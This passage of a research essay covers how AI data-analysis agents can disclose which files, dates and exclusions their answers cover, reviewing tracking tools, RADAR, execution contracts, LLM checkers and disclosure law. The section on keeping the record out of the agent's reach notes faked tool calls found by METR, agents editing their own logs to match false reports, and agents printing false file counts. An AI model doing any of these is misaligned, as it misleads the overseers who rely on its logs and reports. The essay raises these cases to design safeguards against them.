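Every count would still be correct if the agent chose the wrong population, for example by defining a regular customer as someone with two orders when the owner meant ten. The form should therefore mark which entries came from software and which the agent wrote.

Row counts can also hide a loss. If some customers appear twice in the customer list, the join duplicates their orders. If it drops 400 orders and duplicates 400 others, the table has 11,300 rows both before and after the join. The count of distinct order numbers would fall from 11,300 to 10,900, so the software should report both counts after every join.

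### Software that draws the flow diagram

Medical researchers already have tools that produce such counts. *dtrackr* (Challen, 2022), a package for the statistical language R, draws a participant flow diagram from the analysis itself. Analysts often run parts of a script out of order, so the finished script may not match what happened to the data. dtrackr therefore attaches a history to the data table and updates it at each step.

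One of Challen's examples uses a trial in chronic granulomatous disease, with 43 patients on placebo and 46 on the drug. The code excludes patients who are under 5, over 35 or on steroids. The resulting diagram shows, for instance, that seven placebo patients were excluded for being under 5. The final dataset has 74 patients, 36 on placebo and 38 on the drug.

The analyst still writes the labels. In dtrackr's *Consort statement example*, the rule "age<5" is paired with the text "subjects under 5", and the software adds only the number. If an agent wrote "age<=5" by mistake, the diagram would show the correct count for that rule under the wrong label. The eye study lost 184 eyes to a similar error at a cut-off. A flowchart tool from AP-HP, the public hospital group in Paris, allows the same mismatch, because the user types the text for each box and separately names the column that decides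 which rows stay. A diagram for an AI analysis should therefore print the rule from the code beside the label.

ehrapy's *Cohort Tracking* describes a similar tool for the Python language. It logs each filtering step, and it also charts how the make-up of the group changes, for example by race, gender or insurance. This gives readers some help with the judgements in the right-hand column of the table. If the 400 orders without a customer match were nearly all cash sales, a chart of payment methods before and after the join would show the shift.

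These tools start counting from the table the analyst loads, so the shop's two unopened files would not appear unless the system running the agent listed them separately.

### RADAR, a system that rejects some operations

A flow diagram records a faulty step but does not stop it. RADAR, the system Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, also checks some operations while the agent works.

Before the analysis begins, RADAR profiles each file and records how much of the file the profile covers, so readers can tell a full inspection from a look at a few rows. It groups related files, such as one file per year, so that the language model choosing the sources can consider them together. The shop's three annual files would probably form one group. RADAR also reports which sources it inspected and what it left out because of inspection limits, and much of that report could go straight into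 a scope statement.

The agent then works using eight types of operation, including loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query and submitting an answer. Each type has fixed fields for its settings, and the agent must also name the input tables for each query. RADAR stores these entries with what it observed, such as the number of rows in the result.

One check concerns filter values. Suppose the agent filters for "United States" in data that use "USA". The query would run without an error but find nothing. RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the values in that column, which it tests as follows:

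number of different values listed = number of distinct values in the column

The list must also contain no repeats and stay within a set maximum length. If the complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", "United States" cannot match anything, so RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent both values. If the agent has seen only a preview, "United States" might occur further down, so RADAR lets the query run. A scope statement also needs to distinguish complete from partial data, because "no duplicates found" means little unless the form also gives the number of rows checked.

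RADAR also prompts for a matching rule when a query combines two tables without one. In one task, another agent tried to place two top-five rankings side by side without one and got all 25 combinations. When a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR gives the agent information about the likely cause but leaves the decision to the agent, since an empty result can be correct.

### Why RADAR barely reduced scope errors

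To count silent errors, Yan and colleagues examined the runs that scored zero on three sets of data-analysis tasks. DS-STAR had 580 such runs, and 405 of them ended in a silent error. RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same 1,054 tasks with the same language model. It also delivered no answer on only 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR.

The two agents differ in more than their checks, so Yan and colleagues also ran RADAR with its checks, feedback and repairs switched off. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377, which suggests that these features prevented many such errors. Without the initial file inspection, the number rose to 409. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it would miss silent errors in partly correct answers.

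RADAR reduced scope errors much less than errors in transforming the data, such as faulty joins. It made 116 fewer silent errors than DS-STAR, and scope errors accounted for roughly 10 of the 116. Scope errors fell from about 171 to 161 (17.6% to 15.6% of delivered answers), while transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38. More than half of RADAR's remaining silent errors concerned scope or selection.

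Much of this difference probably arises because the checks look for conflicts between an operation and the data. A query for orders from 2025 creates no conflict if the data contain such orders. To see the mistake, a checker also has to know that the owner asked about three years. Comparing the dates in the question with those in the data would catch this mistake, but software would have more trouble with a request about "active customers", which could mean several things.

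RADAR also skips a check when it lacks the necessary observations or cannot handle the query's structure. A scope statement built on such a system should list the skipped checks, or readers may assume that every operation passed.

### Explanations that contradict the query

Even when software supplies the counts, the agent may describe them wrongly. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, describe a hypothetical agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query included them. They propose an execution contract, a short structured record in which the agent commits to a population, tables, filters and a formula. Software can then check whether the query contains the promised filter and withhold the answer if the filter is missing.

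Dutta and Moharir tested the idea on 100 database questions with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared its queries with ones known to be correct. When the model wrote only a query, it answered 20 questions correctly, but 11 of those answers came from queries that failed the check. A query can give the right answer by luck, for example if the records it should have excluded don't affect the result. Such a query may fail when the data change.

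The share of 11 in 20 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 77%. It may also be too high, because the checker rejects some valid queries that it cannot recognise as equivalent to the reference.

The comparison between prose and contracts is more relevant to fixed fields. When the model first summarised its plan in prose, 83 of its queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. When it wrote a contract instead, 82 queries ran and 82 answers were consistent. This is modest evidence that an agent's structured statements match its actions better than its prose does. But contracts did not clearly improve the queries, as 40 passed the full check with a contract and 43 with a prose summary.

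The shop owner has no reference query, so software can confirm that the agent did what it claimed, but not that this was what the owner wanted.

### Linking a claim to the work behind it

A log of several hundred tool calls may contain all the evidence for a claim but be too long for anyone to search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, finds that agent logs need links between generated claims and their evidence, and that general standards for tracing software and data do not provide them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that adds such links. The tool copies the log of an agent session as the agent works, and a language model then groups the entries into steps and connects them. A reader can start from a claim in the report and follow the links to a table, the script that produced it and any test of the result.

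In one session, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script crashed because a software package was missing. The tool connected the crash to the repair, the successful second run and the final report. Similar links could also have revealed the crash and rewrite omitted from one report in the eye study.

The log entries are copies, but the links are a model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues warn can be incomplete or wrong. Their paper describes two sessions and does not measure how often the links are right. The counts in a scope statement should therefore come directly from the log.

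### Language models as checkers

Someone still has to check the entries that need judgement, and a language model is faster than an expert. Several studies have tested models on the related task of judging whether medical papers follow CONSORT or STROBE.

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini to check whether 21,041 trial reports contained each reporting item, not whether the information was accurate. Reviewers examined 2,210 of the model's assessments and judged 81.2% correct and another 10.4% partly correct.

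Models are much worse at finding missing items than at confirming reported ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with expert judgements on 150 trials, using the F1 score, which is 1 only if a model finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best score was about 0.89 for adequately reported items but 0.385 for items that were omitted or inadequately reported. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts on 80.6% of all items, but a program that marked every item as adequately reported would have agreed on about 70%.

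The models often marked an item "not applicable" when the paper didn't mention it. If a paper mentioned no changes to its methods, for example, they marked the item on changes "not applicable", whereas the experts counted it as a failure to report. Srinivasan and colleagues had trouble with the same kind of item and dropped four from their main analysis. The two studies conflict less than their headline scores suggest. Srinivasan and colleagues' F1 score of 0.86 seems to measure how well the model finds items that are present, and the best models in the other study did about equally well on that task.

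A scope statement avoids part of this problem, because simple software can detect an empty field. But a model would still be needed to judge whether "does not apply" is a reasonable entry, and the result may depend on which model the operator picks. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026), three models scored the same 20 trials. The average scores were 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Losses and exclusions after randomisation were among the items on which the models disagreed most. No human experts scored the trials, so the study does not show which model was right.

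*Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with STROBE. ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly agreed with five human reviewers about whether 17 papers reported the number of participants, but agreed much less about missing data and loss to follow-up. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models looked for explicit wording, while an experienced reviewer could infer the answer from a table or flowchart. The prompt had told the models not to infer missing details, which may explain some of the disagreement. Today's strongest models may also do better than the ones in these studies.

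A checker can find more if it has the code as well as the text. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare the written instructions of test tasks with the code that solves and grades them. In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings with 1,000 readings per second, but the reference solution opened a file with 100 per second. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of 24 problems that experts had identified, for under $15. Tu and colleagues still want experts to confirm each finding, since the models may report problems that do not exist.

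### An audit of 36 conference papers

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) tested an AI checker under working conditions. For 36 accepted papers, the authors filled in a checklist with the command that produced each table or figure and any limits on reproducing it. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could, and another reviewed the findings. People approved every request before it went to the authors.

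The audit covered 133 tables and figures and raised 20 issues in ten papers. Fourteen issues involved missing code, nine of them in one paper. The conference closed all 20 after the authors replied or revised their material. In six cases, the agent recommended closure after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, although it had not fully reproduced the result.

Each check had a limit of 30 minutes. For 68 of the 133 tables and figures, full reproduction was not feasible within the available time and resources. An audit therefore needs its own scope statement, since "we audited 133 results" could suggest that the agent reproduced all of them. Nobody had an independent list of the errors in the papers, so the number the audit missed is unknown.

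Dong and colleagues also tested how the authors' checklists influenced the agent by repeating the audit of the ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent marked author action as needed in 71.8% of its assessments with a blank checklist and in 58.1% with a completed one. Some of this drop is reasonable, because authors can explain that private data or long running times prevent a full check.

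But a checklist can also lead a checker away from an error. For one paper, the checklist told the agent to build a table from saved results, and all three runs with that checklist did. One run with a blank checklist went back to the code that generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Similarly, a checker that reads "source: 2025 order file" might check that file carefully and never look for the others. To reduce this risk, the operator could have the checker list the relevant files before it sees the scope statement, though Dong and colleagues did not test this.

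The agent's verdicts also varied between runs. Given the same completed checklists, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of 39 tables and figures for action across three runs. In another case, it reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the submitted code. An operator should not reject a report because of a single AI verdict.

### Time, storage and privacy

Counting records takes little time or money. RADAR completed one set of 104 tasks for $1.16 in total and took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. An AI audit takes far more time and computing. The agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper in the repeat audits with completed checklists, and the repeat audits used about 25 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) per paper. Both the AI audit and the 87-minute expert check tested at *BMJ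 Open* are hard to justify for a short sales report. An operator could run the counts on every report and save the AI and human checks for decisions with more at stake.

The storage needed depends on how much of the analysis the operator keeps. *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that the original data and all intermediate results must remain unaltered, and that storing only the input and final output is not enough. This is easy for 36,000 orders, but a hospital that saved a copy of millions of records after every step would need a lot of space. The hospital could save space by keeping the original data, the code and the counts, and rebuilding the intermediate tables if someone questions the result. This works only if the code gives the same result each time.

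Detailed logs can also expose private information, such as names or diagnoses that the agent displayed while inspecting a file. Dutta and Moharir recommend restricting access to logs, removing sensitive details and limiting how long operators keep them. Even a count can identify someone, for example when a small clinic reports that it excluded one pregnant patient.

*Improving transparency and quality assurance* (O'Sullivan, Markovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for confidential data. Researchers, analysts and information governance staff use a dashboard inside a secure research environment to audit how a team linked its datasets. AI analyses could be handled similarly, with authorised staff able to check the full log and outside readers seeing only the scope statement.

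### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its own log, it can make the log match a false report. METR has found faked tool calls, so this is a practical concern. dtrackr stores its history as part of the data table, so an agent that can change the table could also change the history. This history may be good enough for an honest researcher who wants an accurate diagram, but not for checking an agent.

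The system that runs the tools should write the log itself and store it where the agent has no permission to change files. Kim and colleagues' tool comes close, because it copies records automatically rather than relying on the agent to report its work. They warn that the automatic triggers may miss some kinds of tool use, so they also keep the full session transcript and mark any entries the software does not recognise.

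A log that nobody can alter may still contain a false number. An agent could run code that prints "Files opened: 3 of 3" without opening all three files, and the log would accurately record that output. The software that fills in the scope statement should therefore count the files the system opened and ignore any totals the agent's code prints.

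## Who could require the disclosure, and how compulsory reporting has fared

Software can fill in much of a scope statement from the execution record, but somebody has to require the statement. Journals, regulators, employers or clients, and the companies that build the tools could each refuse an analysis without one.

| Who could refuse | What they can withhold | Who could check | What a breach could cost |
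|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Publication | Editors, reviewers or the journal's software | Rejection, or retraction later |
| Drug regulator | Approval of a medicine | Staff reviewers, who can ask for the data | Delay, refusal or legal penalties |
| Employer or client | Acceptance or payment | Whoever holds the execution record | Repeating the work or losing the contract |
| Company that builds the tool | The finished report | Software that reads the execution record | No report until the fields are complete |

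An employer that runs the agent on its own systems holds the execution record and can check any entry. A client who buys a report from a consultant usually sees only the report, so the contract would have to give the client access to the execution record. There is little evidence on how well such terms work. The best evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from clinical trials.

### A legal duty to report trial results

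The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the people responsible for some trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices to publish their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. As *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains, they must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must submit summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law doesn't cover most of them.

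The results go into fixed fields, which include the number of participants who started and completed the trial and the number analysed for each outcome. This makes the register a close precedent for a scope statement. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) compared the register entries and journal articles for 202 trials. The flow of participants was reported completely in 64% of the register entries and 48% of the articles. Staff at the National Library of Medicine also review the entries, so the fields alone may not explain the difference.

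Many sponsors do not submit the required results, however. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%.

The law allows serious penalties. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, lists a public notice, the loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. The law also allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues beyond 30 days after a notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with a private warning called a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor time to comply. In spring 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reported that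 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists the eight notices and shows no fine for any of them.

The lack of fines is partly the FDA's choice. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but, citing its discretion, would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It has still sent fewer than 250 pre-notices in 13 years.

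On 30 March 2026, the FDA tried a broader approach and messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, another campaign group, believes the agency had never contacted most of these institutions about this duty before. The FDA announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. DeVito and colleagues had found 36.2%. Reporting may have improved, but the two counts used different methods and sets of trials, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to catch up.

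Even a law with no fines probably increases reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that US law mostly did not cover. Only 1.6% met the World Health Organization's voluntary standard for reporting results. Comparing this with the 40.9% compliance rate under the law exaggerates the law's effect, because DeVito and colleagues found that companies comply more often than universities, and the UK universities may have published results elsewhere.

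The FDA can tell from a date and an empty field that results are overdue, so detection is not the main obstacle. An operator could also have software hold back any report with empty fields, which would leave officials no such case to pursue. False entries are harder to punish, because under FDAAA it is a violation to submit false information *knowingly*, and an agent that copied its dates from its plan may not have known they were wrong.

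### Registration as a condition of publication

Journals can penalize researchers without going to court. Since 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they want to publish it, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes. The deadline was in September of that year. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The requirement probably caused this sudden increase.

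Journals did not always enforce the registration requirement. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials published in 2008, some of them in leading general medical journals. They found no registration for 27.6%, and another 13.9% had been registered only after the study ended. Of the adequately registered trials, 31% had some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes.

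An editor who enforces this rule must reject a finished trial, because its investigators can no longer register it on time. That may explain some of the leniency. Rejecting an AI analysis that lacks a scope statement would be much less drastic, since the author could usually rebuild the counts from the data and code and resubmit within days.

### Journals restrict papers from open health data

Journals tightened their rules in 2025 in response to surges in formulaic papers based on NHANES, the American health survey, and FAERS, the FDA's database of suspected side effects. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that about 100 FAERS studies appeared in 2021 and 600 in 2024.

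In May 2025, the publisher Frontiers began to require independent validation of every study of a health dataset. In July, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting unsolicited papers that search FAERS or similar databases for links between drugs and side effects. Such papers had made up nearly 60% of its output in 2024. In September, PLOS introduced common standards on the research question and the age of the dataset. It still asks for a STROBE checklist with observational studies.

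The *Journal of Global Health* chose disclosure instead. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compulsory five-item table for papers based on public data. Authors list their own recent papers of this kind and other groups' studies of the same question in the same dataset. They also explain what is original about the study, how they corrected for testing many hypotheses, and how far they used AI chatbots. No item covers sample size, period or exclusions. The list of related studies could still show what a scope statement cannot, such as dozens of papers that each link a different factor to depression. Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that the table works only if authors are honest.

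More disclosure of scope would not have stopped the FAERS papers. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied them, told Retraction Watch that many include a flow chart of how the authors selected their data. But they lack a research question. One paper reported pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, a drug used to treat that condition.

Refusal had a large effect at individual journals. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 FAERS studies in 2024. By September 2025, it had rejected 739 since July 2024 and published nine since it updated its guidelines that year. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) quotes a statement by the editor of *PLOS ONE* that the journal's rejection rate for papers based on open health data rose from 40% to 94%. Ide and Nakayama think 94% seems high and worry that journals will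 discourage honest exploratory work along with mass-produced papers. The rejection rate cannot show whether they are right to worry, because it does not measure how many of the rejected papers were sound.

*PLOS ONE* had already become stricter before the new policy. In *Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards*, Hoch and Chenette, who both work for PLOS, report that the journal rejected 13% of submissions without review in 2021 and 27% in 2024. They also report that for every paper it published that was linked to a large integrity case, such as one involving a paper mill, the journal stopped 0.7 before publication in 2022 and 9.1 in 2024. The 2024 ratio could still fall if investigators find more problems among the papers published that year.

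The new rules have not yet had a visible effect on the literature as a whole. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted 2.4 times as many NHANES papers in 2025 as in 2022, and 5.6 times as many FAERS papers. Nine heavily used datasets together produced 23,005 papers in 2025, about twice what the earlier trend predicted. This is a weak test of the rules, because many of those papers were already under review or accepted when the rules took effect. But authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, so strict rules at a few publishers may move the problem instead of reducing it.

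### What current law requires of an AI analysis

The European Union's AI Act has the most general transparency duties. Article 50 requires companies that supply AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to add machine-readable marks to what the systems generate. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, although an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, notes a four-month grace period for the marks, which ended on 2 December.

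Organisations that use AI have duties too. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists these duties, including one for AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. A city council that published an AI-written analysis of local crime would have to disclose that AI had generated the text. The Act makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A breach of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

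These duties require disclosure that AI wrote a text, but not which data it used. The council could comply in full without saying that the agent had opened only one of the three years of crime figures. No duty in Article 50 covers sample size, period or exclusions.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, come closer. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the log could supply part of an execution record. The Act's data quality standards, however, cover the data that developers use to train and test a system, not the records behind a particular answer. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An ordinary sales analysis would not be high-risk.

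Under the US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, a company first defines the question and the AI model's role in answering it. It then judges the risk, based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a mistake would be, and plans how to show that the model is credible. The FDA expects the company to describe the data it used to develop and test the model, in more detail when the risk is higher. The guidance has no fixed fields for the records, dates and exclusions behind each analysis. It also does not cover AI that helps to draft a submission without affecting the reliability of study results.

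Drug regulators already get most of this information by another route. Under E3, a 1995 international guideline on trial reports, companies account for every patient who entered a trial and list those they excluded from the analysis of the drug's effect, with reasons. This applies whether a person or an AI did the analysis. Of the areas discussed here, only medicine regulation has a powerful gatekeeper that already expects something like a scope statement.

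Consumer protection law applies much more widely but is less specific. US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. In April 2025, the FTC accused the company Workado of misrepresenting a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised that it built the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the FTC said the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing. The alleged misstatement was about scope, although it concerned training data and appeared in an advertisement.

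A company that advertised "analyses all your files" could face a similar case if its agent often skipped some. It is less clear whether one false sentence in an agent's report would count as the company's own deceptive claim. The FTC does not specify what a report on data must contain, and it usually acts after customers have complained or lost money. But its policy supports correcting the main claim first, because many people read only the headline, and accurate details further down may not make up for a false one.

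### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

Even if lawmakers closed these gaps, readers might not benefit. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosure is very common and rarely works. Most people do not read the forms, and those who do often fail to understand them or use them in their decisions. A single form can be too long, and even short forms become too many to read when every bank, doctor and website must supply one.

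Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why the forms keep growing. Disclosure costs a government little and offends few people, so lawmakers turn to it after each scandal, and when it fails they usually require more. Medical checklists have also grown, though for different reasons. CONSORT had 22 items in 2001, 25 in 2010 and 30 in 2025.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that simplifying a form does not simplify the decision behind it. Their argument anticipates supporters of a scope statement who reply that theirs would be short. The case studies of AI analyses partly support this argument, because the fields that reveal the less obvious errors also make the form longer and harder for a shop owner to use.

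A better reply is that software can check the form and warn the owner only when something is missing. The owner would then have nothing to read after most analyses, and the full form could be as long as an accountant or auditor needed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people making unfamiliar decisions want advice more than data, and a warning such as "This answer covers only 2025" is close to advice.

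This works for gaps that software can recognise, but somebody still has to read and understand the entries that need judgement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also raise a political risk of disclosure in general, that a government will settle for a disclosure form when it could have required something more effective. If an agent skips files, requiring it to open them or stop and ask might help the owner more than any disclosure.

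### Defaults in the tools

Most everyday analyses never reach a journal or a regulator. A shop owner, for example, asks a question, reads the answer and orders stock. Only the company that built the tool can require a scope statement in such cases. It could have the software include one by default and let users turn it off.

Statistical software has had small defaults of this kind for years. R includes a practice dataset of 153 days of air measurements in New York. If an analyst uses it to model ozone from sunlight, wind and temperature, the standard summary shows that R deleted 42 observations because of missing values. Stata, another statistical program, prints how many rows matched and how many did not when an analyst merges two tables. The merge function in pandas, a popular Python library that AI agents often use, prints no such count unless the programmer writes extra code. A default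 like Stata's would make errors like the lost year of data in the example from Yan and colleagues easier to notice.

But the reader may not see a count that appears on the analyst's screen. Most of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed did not mention missing data, even though common statistical programs report it. The tool would therefore have to put the counts in the report itself, so that an author or agent could not accidentally omit them.

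A default also removes the work of filling in the form. Four journals in the *Science* family have required a reporting checklist for life sciences papers since 2019, and many authors find it time-consuming, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*.

Companies have a reason not to disclose scope, because a tool that prints "Files opened: 1 of 3" looks worse than a rival that skips the same files and prints nothing. Large customers could change this incentive by refusing to buy tools without a scope statement. Small customers would also benefit if the company used the same default for everyone.

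A government could also require the default. Article 50 already does this for the marks on AI-generated content, placing the duty on the company that supplies the system and not on each person who uses it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* includes suppliers outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market. A similar duty to disclose scope would reach the shop owner without an inspector seeing the sales report. It would be harder to enforce against someone who builds an agent at home from an open-weight model, and a user could still copy the answer into an email without the form.

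No published trial seems to have tested a scope statement as a default in a widely used tool. A company could run such a trial cheaply by turning the statement on for a random half of its users, then asking both groups which files and dates the tool's answer covered.
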